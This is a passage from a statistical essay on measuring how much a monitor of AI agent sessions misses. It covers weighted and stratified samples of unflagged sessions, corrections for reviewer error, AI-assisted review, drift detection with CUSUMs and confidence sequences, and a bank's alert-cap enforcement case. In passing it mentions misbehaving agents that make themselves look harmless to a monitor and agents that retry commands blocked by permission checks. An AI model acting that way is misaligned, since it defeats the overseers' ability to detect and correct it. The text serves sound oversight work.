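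|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 8,000 | 500 | 10 | 16 | 160 | 270 |
| Middling | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 | 90 | 430 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 1,800 |

The weight is one divided by a session's chance of selection. Reviewers read 500 of the 8,000 near-line sessions, so each had a 1 in 16 chance and stands for 16 sessions. Adding up the weights of all the bad sessions estimates the total:

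10 × 16 + 1 × 90 = 250 misses

This puts recall at about 62%. The method, called Horvitz–Thompson estimation, works whenever every session has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Without the weights, eleven bad sessions in 3,000 would suggest a rate of 0.37%, or about 3,700 misses instead of 250.

If the low-scoring sessions are clean, the stratified sample's estimate of 250 has a standard error of about 100, compared with about 290 for a plain random sample of the same size. But if the low-scoring group contains 500 bad sessions, the stratified sample is slightly worse, with a standard error of about 560 compared with about 500 for the plain sample. The benefit of stratifying depends on the monitor's scores being right about most of the sessions it did not flag, which the sample is partly meant to check.

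The upper limits show the same weakness. A clean sample of 1,500 from the low-scoring group would not be surprising even if the group held 1,800 bad sessions. A plain random sample of 3,000 would have put about 2,700 reviews in that group and, if all were clean, lowered the limit to about 1,000. To bound all three groups at once with 95% confidence, each limit needs a higher confidence level, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain. The total is then about 3,300 misses, and recall could be as low as 11%, compared with the 62% from the same data. The 11% is cautious because all three groups are unlikely to be at their limits together.

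Finding a single case among the low-scoring sessions would have added 600 to the estimate and cut estimated recall from 62% to 32%. That large weight is correct because the reviewers skipped 599 similar sessions for each one they read, though whoever presents the result may be tempted to dismiss the case as a fluke. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with simulated payments in *AMLworld-Compact*. Their weighted samples gave good estimates, but the intervals stayed wide.

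Now suppose staff had run only the near-line test and found that 10 of 500 sessions just under the threshold were bad. They could estimate 160 misses in that group, but the sample would give them no basis for assuming a miss rate among the other 990,000 unflagged sessions. Treating those sessions as clean would give recall of 400 out of 560, or 71%. If staff instead applied the 2% rate to all the unflagged sessions, they would get about 20,000 misses and recall of 2%.

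Even if staff read all 8,000 near-line sessions and knew exactly how many were bad, they would still have no information about the rest. Weighting cannot fix this, because sessions with no chance of selection never enter the sample and so cannot be weighted.

Sessions that score far below the alert threshold are probably safer, on average, than those just under it. But if staff assume only that the rate of misses is no higher further down, the 2% rate near the threshold allows up to 19,800 misses among the other 990,000 sessions. To get a useful limit, they must assume that the rate falls steeply, and by how much. That assumption fails for misbehaving agents that the monitor does not understand at all and for those that can make themselves look harmless, because both will get low scores.

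### When reviewers get it wrong

All of these calculations assume that reviewers recognise every bad session they read and never mark a good one as bad. Even a low rate of good sessions marked as bad can make the estimate much too high.

Suppose 1,000 of a million unflagged sessions are bad, a false omission rate of 0.1%. A simple random sample of 3,000 then contains about three bad sessions. A reviewer who is right about 99.5% of the time catches all three but also wrongly marks 0.5% of the good sessions as bad, which adds about 15. The reviewer reports 18 bad sessions, a rate of 0.6%, and the company concludes that its monitor missed 6,000 bad sessions when it missed only 1,000.

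In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening. Let *p* be the share of cases that the reviewer condemns, *s* the reviewer's sensitivity (the share of bad cases condemned) and *c* the specificity (the share of good cases cleared). The condemned cases are a mixture of rightly condemned bad ones and wrongly condemned good ones:

*p* = *sq* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)

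Solving for the true rate *q* gives

*q* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

With *p* = 0.006, *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.995, the formula correctly gives 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same formula for AI models that grade other models' answers. It can work well there because wrong answers are common, but it is much less useful for a sample of unflagged sessions.

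Correcting the sample for the reviewer's errors requires a very accurate figure for the reviewer's specificity. With 18 finds, the estimated number of misses is zero if the true specificity is 99.4% and 2,000 if it is 99.6%. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, the company would need to test the reviewer on about 19,000 sessions that it already knew to be good, more than six times the size of the sample it is trying to correct.

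Even when the company knows the specificity exactly, chance can distort the corrected rate. The reviewer will report 18 finds on average, but about one time in five will report fewer than 15, which makes the corrected rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, sets such results to zero. This is a reasonable convention, but a monitor with a corrected rate of zero may still have missed some cases.

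The correction also fails when the first judge finds nothing, because with *p* = 0 the formula gives zero or less whatever the sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that without independent human data, a check that finds nothing cannot put any limit on the true defect rate.

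*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the formula's denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/*J*², so with a poor judge the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. But a high *J* is not enough when bad cases are rare. The reviewer with 15 false finds, for example, has a *J* of 0.995.

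Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's accuracy once and reusing the result. On biology questions, one AI judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. Using the same calibration for different models can reverse which one appears more accurate. A company runs the same risk if it calibrates its reviewers on last year's agents and applies the correction to new agents.

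An easier way to deal with false finds is to have someone else carefully re-examine every find. Because bad sessions are rare, a sample of 3,000 produces only 18 finds, so the company can spend several hours on each. That rarity also makes the formula work poorly, but the correction for specificity is unnecessary if the second review clears the 15 good sessions.

However, rechecking the sessions that the first reviewer marked as bad cannot recover the bad sessions that reviewer missed. To account for these, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the upper limit on the rate of bad sessions by the lowest reviewer sensitivity that the company can defend. If reviewers catch at least 80% of the bad sessions they read, the upper limit after 3,000 clean reviews rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, and the lower limit on recall falls from 29% to 24%. Showing recall of 90% would take about 84,000 reviews instead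 of 67,000.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) planned their samples on this basis in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. To rule out flaws in 5% or more of the transcripts from a test of AI agents, they would need 59 clean transcripts if reviewers caught every flaw. They called for about 75 for human reviewers, assuming 80% sensitivity, and about 120 for an AI scanner, assuming 50%.

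The result then depends on the assumed sensitivity of 80%. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, so 80% may be too high for long agent sessions. Sensitivity is likely to be lowest for well-hidden misbehaviour, which a monitor is also most likely to miss.

### Sessions that belong together

One engineer's job may start hundreds of agent sessions, all with the same instructions and the same fault. Whether this repetition matters depends on how staff draw the sample and what question they want to answer.

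Drawing individual sessions at random from the full list is enough to justify the limit of about 1,000 misses this month, however the bad sessions cluster. But the count does not distinguish 1,000 separate incidents from one faulty job that ran 1,000 times, and those call for very different responses. The limit is also a weaker guide to next month, when the faulty job may be gone or another may have started.

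If staff instead pick jobs and read several sessions from each, which is easier because they have to learn the background only once, they learn less than the number of sessions suggests. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of sessions read per job and *ρ* measures how alike sessions in the same job are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Say staff read ten sessions from each of 300 jobs, and *ρ* is 0.5. The 3,000 reviews are then worth about 545 independent ones. With no finds, the monitor could have missed about 5,500 sessions, and recall could be as low as 7%.

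Reading one random session from each of many jobs avoids the problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do this when they test a filter on groups of reworded sentences, because one draw per group lets them use the exact binomial limit. With 300 groups and no escapes, that limit is 1.2%, while a general-purpose bound based on every sentence in every group would be about 7.8%. But one draw per group counts a job with two sessions as much as a job with 2,000, so staff who want the share of sessions need to weight the results by job size.

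When a sample contains finds, another option is to measure the uncertainty by resampling whole groups. The study of AI-written peer reviews compared 65,704 pairs of comments from only 82 papers. Its intervals come from redrawing the 82 papers thousands of times, keeping each paper's pairs together. Treating the pairs as independent would have made the result look far more certain than it was. This method doesn't work for a sample with no finds, because every redraw would also have none.

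### Letting a second AI do most of the reading

A company that cannot pay people to read 67,000 sessions may be able to pay for an AI model to read all 998,000. The AI's verdicts will contain errors, but people can check a random few thousand and correct for them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this that needs no assumptions about how the AI works. For a rate, the estimate is

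AI's average verdict on all sessions + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the checked sessions

The first part of the estimate is precise but biased, because the AI makes mistakes. The second part measures that bias on sessions that people have also read. If the AI labels too many sessions as bad, the correction is negative and lowers the estimate. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't require knowing the AI's sensitivity or specificity, as long as the human verdicts are right and people choose the checked sessions at random.

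How much human labeling an AI reviewer saves depends on how closely its verdicts track the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between the two sets of verdicts. The paper also shows how to calculate *R*² from the rate of bad cases and the AI's sensitivity and specificity.

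Suppose the AI labels 80% of bad sessions and 0.5% of good ones as bad. If half of all sessions were bad, *R*² would be 0.66, and using the AI would reduce the number of human reviews needed by about two-thirds. When one session in 1,000 is bad, *R*² is only 0.11, because about 5,000 of the roughly 5,800 unflagged sessions the AI labels as bad are good. A sample of 3,000 human reviews then shrinks only to about 2,700. Cutting the AI's false positive rate to 0.05% would increase the reduction to about half.

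The original method would do harm here because it gives the AI's verdicts full weight. By the formulas in Chen and colleagues, the company would need about five times as many human reviews as it would if it ignored the AI. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing the weight from the data. In this example the best weight is about 0.14, so the AI's verdicts have little effect on the estimate.

It would be better to use the AI's verdicts to choose which sessions people read. The 5,800 sessions that the AI judged bad contain about 800 of the 1,000 bad ones, so they make a useful stratum. If people read about 100 sessions from this stratum and 680 from the rest, and weight the results, the standard error is the same as for a plain random sample of 3,000, with about three-quarters less reading.

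*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a procedure that picks the next case for human review according to where the model is least certain, then updates the model after each verdict. To keep the estimate unbiased, the procedure divides each correction by the chance of having picked that case and keeps a minimum chance of selection for every remaining case. Tests on eight datasets gave mixed results against simpler methods, and the paper reports that the basic formula can produce too narrow an interval after only a few reviews.

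Rare misses would make that problem worse. In the design with 780 reviews, 680 of the sessions come from a group of 992,000 that still contains about 200 bad ones. Nearly nine times in ten, the reviewers will find none of them, and the estimate will leave out all 200. Otherwise, each bad session they find will add about 1,450 to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased because these errors average out over many repetitions, but a company that runs the test once will usually see a clean result and an interval that is too narrow. By the rule of three, 680 clean reviews are consistent with up to about 4,400 misses in that group.

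The second AI's verdicts can therefore greatly improve the estimate for the kinds of misbehaviour it can recognise. Ruling out misses everywhere still requires at least about 20,000 human reviews, however much other information the company has. If the second AI comes from the same family as the monitor, it may well overlook the same sessions, and only people reading sessions that both models cleared would find the misbehaviour in them.

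## Detecting change across repeated samples

Staff can estimate how much a monitor currently misses from one random sample of unflagged cases. To detect drift, they repeat the sampling on a schedule, using the same rules for drawing and judging cases, and check whether the estimate has changed by more than chance would explain. They then have to investigate the cause of any such change.

### Four things that can move the estimate

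The false omission rate can change just because the mix of work does. Suppose 0.05% of unflagged coding sessions are bad, compared with 0.4% of unflagged server management sessions. If server management grows from one-seventh of all sessions to three-sevenths, the overall false omission rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, even though the agent and the monitor are just as good as before. Staff can spot this by recalculating the new estimate with the old mix of work, which brings it back to 0.1%.

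The agent can also change, because of a new model, prompt or set of tools. The monitor can change too, since it may be an AI model that its maker updates. Reviewers may become stricter or more lenient, which changes the estimate even though the true rate has stayed the same.

A frozen set helps to separate these causes. Staff keep a few hundred past cases with settled labels and never alter them. Each period, the monitor rescores these cases, and staff mix some of them, unmarked, into the ordinary queue for reviewers to judge again.

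| What changed | Monitor's scores on the frozen set | Reviewers' verdicts on the frozen set | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Same | Same | Estimate recalculated with the old mix of jobs |
| Agent | Same | Same | Old and new versions given identical tasks |
| Monitor | Different | Same | Log of monitor versions and prompts |
| Reviewers | Same | Different | Changes in staff, guidance or workload |

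Staff cannot use the frozen set to distinguish changes in the activity from changes in the agent, because neither can affect cases already on file. To tell them apart, staff need a dated log of every change to the agent's model, prompt and tools.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested the frozen set on AI judges. Li kept 200 answers with human labels and had the current judge re-score one of them every fifth step. When a newer, slightly more generous model replaced the judge, the check detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 frozen answers, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

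A frozen set that is too small can also mislead. In another test, Li made the judge much harsher, so the product's scores fell although the product was unchanged. With the smaller set, the alarm for the product went off long before the alarm for the judge, and the drop was wrongly attributed to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

Staff should look at more than the average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three AI judges and their successors score the same research proposals. One successor gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a sensible, specific comment on each. A monitor that failed this way would flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, wherever staff set the threshold.

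Zhang and Yang recommend a remedy for each fault. If all scores have shifted together, staff can adjust for the shift. If the order of the cases has changed, they have to re-score the cases, and if the scores have bunched together, they should not use the new version. About 200 calls to the new model are enough to identify the fault. But in one of the three replacements, the shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the frozen cases, some of which were specially constructed, and only 0.11 on a wider pool. It is therefore safer to fill the frozen set mostly with real sessions, including bad ones found in earlier samples.

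Reviewers may drift because bad cases are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched for targets, for example in medical scans or luggage. As targets became rarer, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, and in some experiments the miss rate rose from 10% to 30% or 40%. Experience may not help much, since Caruso and colleagues report in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that both experts and novices became stricter about what they identified as a cancerous blood cell.

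The effect was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Without feedback, people who sort cases into categories can do the opposite and start to count milder cases as bad. Most of these experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of cases, so little is known about how large either effect is at 0.1%.

Reviewer drift could hide most of a real change. If the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% while reviewers go from catching 90% of bad sessions to catching 65%, the measured rate rises only from 0.09% to 0.13%. Mixing a fixed set of known bad sessions into the review queue measures this loss and may also reduce it. In some experiments, showing people frequent targets in short bursts, with feedback, made them more willing to report rare targets afterwards.

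### What it costs to notice a doubling

Suppose staff want to know whether the false omission rate has risen from *q*₁ to *q*₂ between two periods. The standard formula for the number of reviews in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)] / (*q*₂ − *q*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, *n* is about 23,500. A company that reads 3,000 sessions a month would need nearly eight months to read that many for each period. If it compared one month with the next, it would expect to find three bad sessions and then six, and its chance of detecting the doubling would be less than one in five.

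Smaller changes take far more reviews to detect. When half the launderers the invented bank had been catching learned to stay below its cash rule, its false omission rate rose from 0.08% to 0.09%. Detecting that rise would take about 1.3 million reviews a month, which is more than the number of transactions the bank handles.

Stratification can reduce the number of reviews needed to detect the doubling from 23,500 per period to about 6,100. The second AI reader described earlier put 800 of the 1,000 missed sessions into a group of 5,800. The reduction comes from reading about one session from that group for every seven from the rest. This assumes that the second AI still identifies four-fifths of the bad sessions after the change. If it identifies none of the new ones, the chance of detecting the doubling falls from 80% to roughly 50%.

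*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to tests of language models that rarely fail. The method searches for the kinds of input on which a model fails most often and draws more tests from them. It also draws some tests from the ordinary distribution, so that no single failure gets an enormous weight. A sample of live sessions needs the same mixture, because new misses may occur in different kinds of sessions from the old ones.

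Another option is to track a more common behaviour that tends to accompany the serious one. For example, if agents retry commands blocked by a permission check in 1% of unflagged sessions, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 2,300 reviews per period. This is far fewer than tracking the serious behaviour directly would take, but it works only if the two behaviours rise and fall together. If the company trains its agents to stop retrying blocked commands, retries will fall whether or not serious misbehaviour does.

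### Ten months of samples

Staff who sample every month can update a running record and stop as soon as it shows a change, without waiting for two complete periods. Suppose the false omission rate is known from long experience to be 0.1%, reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged sessions a month, and the rate doubles after the fourth month.

| Month | Bad sessions found | CUSUM (alarm at 8) | Lower limit on the average rate so far |
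|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.008% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.036% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.044% |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.063% |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.072% |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0.085% |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 0.091% |
| 9 | 7 | 11 | 0.099% |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 0.101% |

The simplest record is a control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. Staff plot each month's rate and raise an alarm if it falls outside limits around the usual rate *p*. NCSS's *P Charts*, a software manual, gives the limits as

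*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here the upper limit is 0.27%, so the alarm goes off if reviewers find nine or more bad sessions in a month. They never find that many, so the chart misses the doubling. NCSS warns that this kind of chart is poor at detecting gradual trends and small shifts, because it tests each month separately.

Wang (2009) points out in *Comparison of p control charts for low defective rate* that the chart is also less reliable for rare events. Its limits are based on the normal curve, which would give about one false alarm above the upper limit every 740 months. With an average of three finds a month, the actual rate is about one every 260 months.

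A CUSUM, or cumulative sum, carries evidence forward from month to month. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) describes an early use of the version for yes-or-no outcomes, to track whether a surgeon's death rate had risen. Every bad session adds ln(*q*₂/*q*₁) to the score and every good one subtracts a little. For a doubling from 0.1%, that works out at 0.693 for a bad session and 0.001 for a good one, so 3,000 reviews cancel out 4.3 finds. Rounding to 4 gives a rule that staff can apply by hand:

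*C* = max(0, previous *C* + finds − 4)

The score stays at zero through the first four months, then climbs and reaches the alarm level of 8 in month eight. Staff choose that level by looking at the average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change.

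| True false omission rate | Control chart: average months to alarm | CUSUM: average months to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no change) | 260 | 400 |
| 0.15% | 25 | 12 |
| 0.2% | 6.5 | 4.6 |

The CUSUM is better in every row. It also needs fewer reviews than the 23,500 per period above, mostly because it treats the old rate as known. If the old rate was actually 0.12%, false alarms will be more frequent.

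Staff can also adjust the CUSUM for the mix of jobs. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes how hospitals adjust for their mix of patients by giving each patient an expected failure rate based on that patient's risks. An AI company could likewise give server sessions a higher expected rate than coding sessions, so that an increase in server work alone would not trigger an alarm.

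The last column of the first table is a confidence sequence, a series of limits that hold at every moment together, with 95% confidence. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) derives such sequences from imaginary bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and doubles the money at each bad session, but pays a small fee, a fraction of about *q*, at every session. If *q* is the true rate, the expected fortune never grows. After *n* sessions with *k* bad ones, the fortune is

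2ᵏ × e^(−*nq*)

A fortune that is not expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So with 95% confidence it is under $20 at all times, which means that

*q* > (0.693*k* − 3.00) / *n*

If the true rate varies, *q* is its average so far. Staff can check this limit every day and stop whenever they like. The limit passes 0.1% in month ten, two months after the CUSUM alarm. This method is slower but gives a stronger guarantee. It has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while a CUSUM will eventually raise one if it runs long enough.

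An ordinary one-sided 95% limit, calculated from the same totals, would have passed 0.1% in month seven. But that limit is valid only for a single look at a time fixed in advance. Each further look adds another chance of a false alarm, and twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one. Li repeated an ordinary test after every new observation on streams in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of them.

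In an average taken since the start, good early months dilute bad recent ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses this by also building confidence sequences backwards from the present and checking whether they agree with the forward one. This method detects more harmful changes sooner.

Pooling all kinds of work can also hide a change. In Li's experiments, a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild fall in quality in one topic, at any of the three sampling rates. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it. But when misbehaviour is rare, dividing 3,000 reviews among ten kinds of work leaves each chart with an average of one case every three or four months.

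### Adding machine labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied confidence sequences to deployed models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They wanted an alarm that people could check continuously and that harmless changes in the data would not set off. It goes off when a lower limit on the model's average error since launch exceeds an upper limit on its original error by more than a margin the operator will tolerate. They used an upper limit because they had only an estimate of the original error.

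The previous method needs a true label for every case it uses. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) added machine labels and used the few human labels to correct the bias in the machine ones. In one test, a language model answered questions that became harder partway through, and each step supplied one true label and 15 machine labels. The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone.

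This gain is fairly small, and even the faster alarm came 220 steps late. The gain would probably be smaller still for missed misbehaviour, where machine labels help less. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a company that would have to investigate each one.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hospitals should use tests like these, but says its framework does not yet cover language models and agents. The unsolved problems it lists include changing prompts, random variation in output, and feedback between a model and its users.

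### Signals that need no labels

Labels are slow and expensive, so many teams watch quantities that a computer can calculate from unreviewed cases. Lenders have long used the population stability index, or PSI. They sort cases into bins, such as ranges of the monitor's score, and compare each bin's share now, *P*, with its share in a reference period, *Q*:

PSI = Σ (*P* − *Q*) × ln(*P*/*Q*)

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual interpretation of the population stability index. Values below 0.1 indicate no substantial change, values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate a small change, and values above 0.25 indicate a substantial change. These cut-offs are only conventions. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper one at 0.2, and the right value depends on the sample size and the number of bins. The index is infinite if a bin is empty in one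 period but not in the other.

Suppose 1% of unflagged sessions score just under the threshold, 9% score in the middle and 90% score low. A new and harmless kind of job raises the middle share to 30% and cuts the low share to 69%. The PSI is 0.31, a substantial change, although the monitor misses no more sessions than before. If instead the number of missed sessions doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in a million, the PSI is about 0.00001 if all the additional missed sessions move from the low group to the middle, and zero if they stay in the low group.

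*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that methods based on the distribution of data need no labels but can detect shifts that don't affect performance. They can also miss a change that does affect performance if the new bad cases look like the old good ones.

Alert volume has the same weakness, because missed cases raise no alerts. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, looked for a better signal in classifiers that block unsafe exchanges with a language model. They trained small models to estimate, from the classifier's internal state, the chance that each verdict was wrong. They then used a CUSUM to detect a rise in doubtful verdicts.

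This detected all ten simulated attack campaigns without new labels. But when the first alarm came, the attack typically already made up 11.5% of traffic, more than a hundred times the 0.1% in the examples here. The small models had also been trained on labelled cases, and they would miss a type of harm that leaves the classifier's internal state looking normal.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models as its signal, and its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data. Signals like these are useful for deciding when to order extra reviews. Unlike human samples, they are fast and inexpensive enough to run every hour, but a week without alarms is not evidence that misses have stayed level.

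### When to recalibrate

An alarm does not by itself justify a new threshold. If the reviewers have drifted, they need retraining. If the trouble began with a new version of the agent or the monitor, restoring the old version may be the quickest fix. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that several recent methods cover only when to retrain a model, not when to restore an earlier version or alert a person. Lowering the threshold helps when the new misses score just below it. If they score near the bottom of the range, a threshold low enough to catch them would flag most of the company's sessions.

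The bank with the cash rule found one reportable case among 120 in the band below its threshold, and seven a year later. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the bank has not shown that anything changed.

The bank may still be right to lower the threshold, because that decision depends on the current yield, not on whether it has risen. Seven in 120 is 5.8%, with a 95% interval that starts at about 2.4%. At $100 a review, one reportable case costs about $1,700 to find, or $4,200 if the yield is at the bottom of the interval. If the bank values a missed case at $5,000, it should lower the threshold on either figure. Using the lower end is a sensible general rule because it keeps a bank from moving its threshold after every lucky or unlucky sample.

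Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that decide a case alone when their confidence passes a threshold, which the operator sets to achieve a promised accuracy. Thresholds chosen from the best estimate, with no margin for error, missed that accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the test data resembled the data used to choose them. A method that accepted only thresholds backed by statistical proof met it in all 190. When the data drifted and the model got worse, rechecking the threshold in every period maintained the promised accuracy most often but required more labels.

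A video service described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) checks its AI judge on about 300 explanations a week, each labelled by at least three people. An alarm goes off if the judge's agreement with the majority falls two standard deviations below that of the individual raters. A new set of instructions then has to pass a manual review, and staff keep the old set in case they need to restore it. No alarm went off in the five-week trial. The margin widens when raters disagree more, which is a sensible way to allow for hard cases but would also make the judge look acceptable if the raters were careless.

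Recalibrating only after an alarm can save a lot of work. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a policy triggered by drift retrained the model once and made two smaller recalibrations over nine years, and the model ranked cases almost as well as one retrained every year. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is live, so the delay also matters. A company might lower its threshold during that delay.

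Staff need a new baseline after any change, but repeated resets can slowly make a bad situation seem normal. Sandoval and Topcu reset their monitor after each repair so that its baseline includes the attack at the level it had reached when the alarm went off. This avoids repeated alarms about a problem that has been dealt with. But if a company resets its baseline every month, a false omission rate that grows by 10% a month may never trigger an alarm, even though it will triple in a year. A fixed ceiling that staff cannot reset without senior approval guards against this.

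The random sample has to continue after recalibration, partly because the next version of the monitor will be trained on whatever cases people have reviewed. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) explains that in card fraud, staff never learn whether the payments they blocked were fraudulent, but they eventually find out about the fraud they missed. In money laundering, by contrast, missed cases stay hidden because no customer complains.

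If a bank trains a new monitor only on reviewed alerts, the training data contains no examples of the laundering that the old monitor missed. If the bank adds unflagged cases and labels them all as legitimate, it trains the new monitor to give this laundering low scores. Nobody then reviews those cases, and the next round of training repeats the error with more mislabeled cases.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds the same danger in insurance, where investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to the model's estimate that they are fraudulent. This is better than investigating only the top-rated claims, but a claim the model rates at 0.01% is a thousand times less likely to be investigated than one it rates at 10%. Reviewers would rarely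 see the cases the model is most wrong about, so some reviews still have to come from a plain random sample. At 3,000 reviews a month and a false omission rate of 0.1%, such a sample yields about 36 missed cases a year. Staff should keep some of these out of training and use them to test the new monitor.

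## What enforcement files and bank data show

U.S. Bank tested below the alert threshold for about five years, found many reportable cases, and then stopped testing. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), both from February, describe the case. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the US Treasury bureau that enforces the rules on suspicious activity reports. The complaint consists of allegations, but the bank settled the case and admitted some of the facts.

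### A fixed number of alerts

In 2004 the bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace. Its Security Blanket component scored customers' activity every month. On the vendor's advice, the bank set it to raise alerts on a fixed number of the highest-scoring accounts rather than on every account above a certain score. That number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. The bank also ran 22 rules, called Queries, and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most.

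A cap of 500 alerts acts as an alert threshold that moves with the scores. If suspicious activity doubles, the 500th-highest score rises, and an account that would have triggered an alert last month may not trigger one now. Staff still see 500 alerts, so they lose even the crude warning that a jump in alerts would give.

Under another rule, an account that had triggered a Query could not trigger one again for 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report. A consultant later examined three Queries and estimated how many productive alerts this rule had suppressed in 2013. The U.S. Department of Justice puts the estimate at up to 6,000, and FinCEN at 6,888.

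The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. According to the complaint, it had 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. By 2007, an employee had noted that staffing levels increasingly determined the number of Query alerts, and called this "a risk item". The OCC warned the bank several times against tailoring its monitoring to its staffing levels.

From 2007, the bank sampled Query alerts from just below the caps and had investigators review them. In November 2011, staff summarised the past year's results. According to FinCEN, an average of 50% of the reviewed transactions led to a suspicious activity report. The complaint gives average rates between 30% and 80%. The range may cover different Queries or rounds of testing, but neither document explains the difference. Neither gives the number of cases reviewed, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for either figure.

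Even a 30% yield is very high, given that the invented bank lowered its cash threshold because of a band in which about 6% of cases merited a report. At a yield of 50% and $100 a review, each extra report would cost $200 to find. A yield that high just below the threshold also suggests that there were many reportable cases further down, though the samples could not show how far down they went.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator could easily argue that the tests "should lead to an increase in the number of queries worked". Instead, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. Both agencies conclude that it stopped them because the results showed a problem it was not fixing, and the complaint calls the bank's explanation a pretext.

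Other checks also failed. In 2013, employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the bank's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps. The OCC had found in 2008 that nobody had validated SearchSpace, and in 2010 that the validator was not independent. After that, the employee who managed the software wrote the validations and had a colleague sign them. He told the colleague that outside auditors would cost tens of thousands of dollars and that "you are sufficient" until a regulator insisted on them.

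The bank's sampling was good enough to find the problem. But the results went to managers who would have had to pay for more investigators and who could also cancel the tests. Sending the results directly to the board or the regulator would have made the tests much harder to cancel.

### Two small samples and a large look-back

The bank began to deal with the caps in June 2014, after questions from the OCC. The consultant it hired sampled accounts that had fallen below them:

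| Monitor | Accounts sampled | Productive or potentially productive | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 68 | 26 | 38% | 28% to 50% |
| Security Blanket | 97 | 21 | 22% | 15% to 31% |

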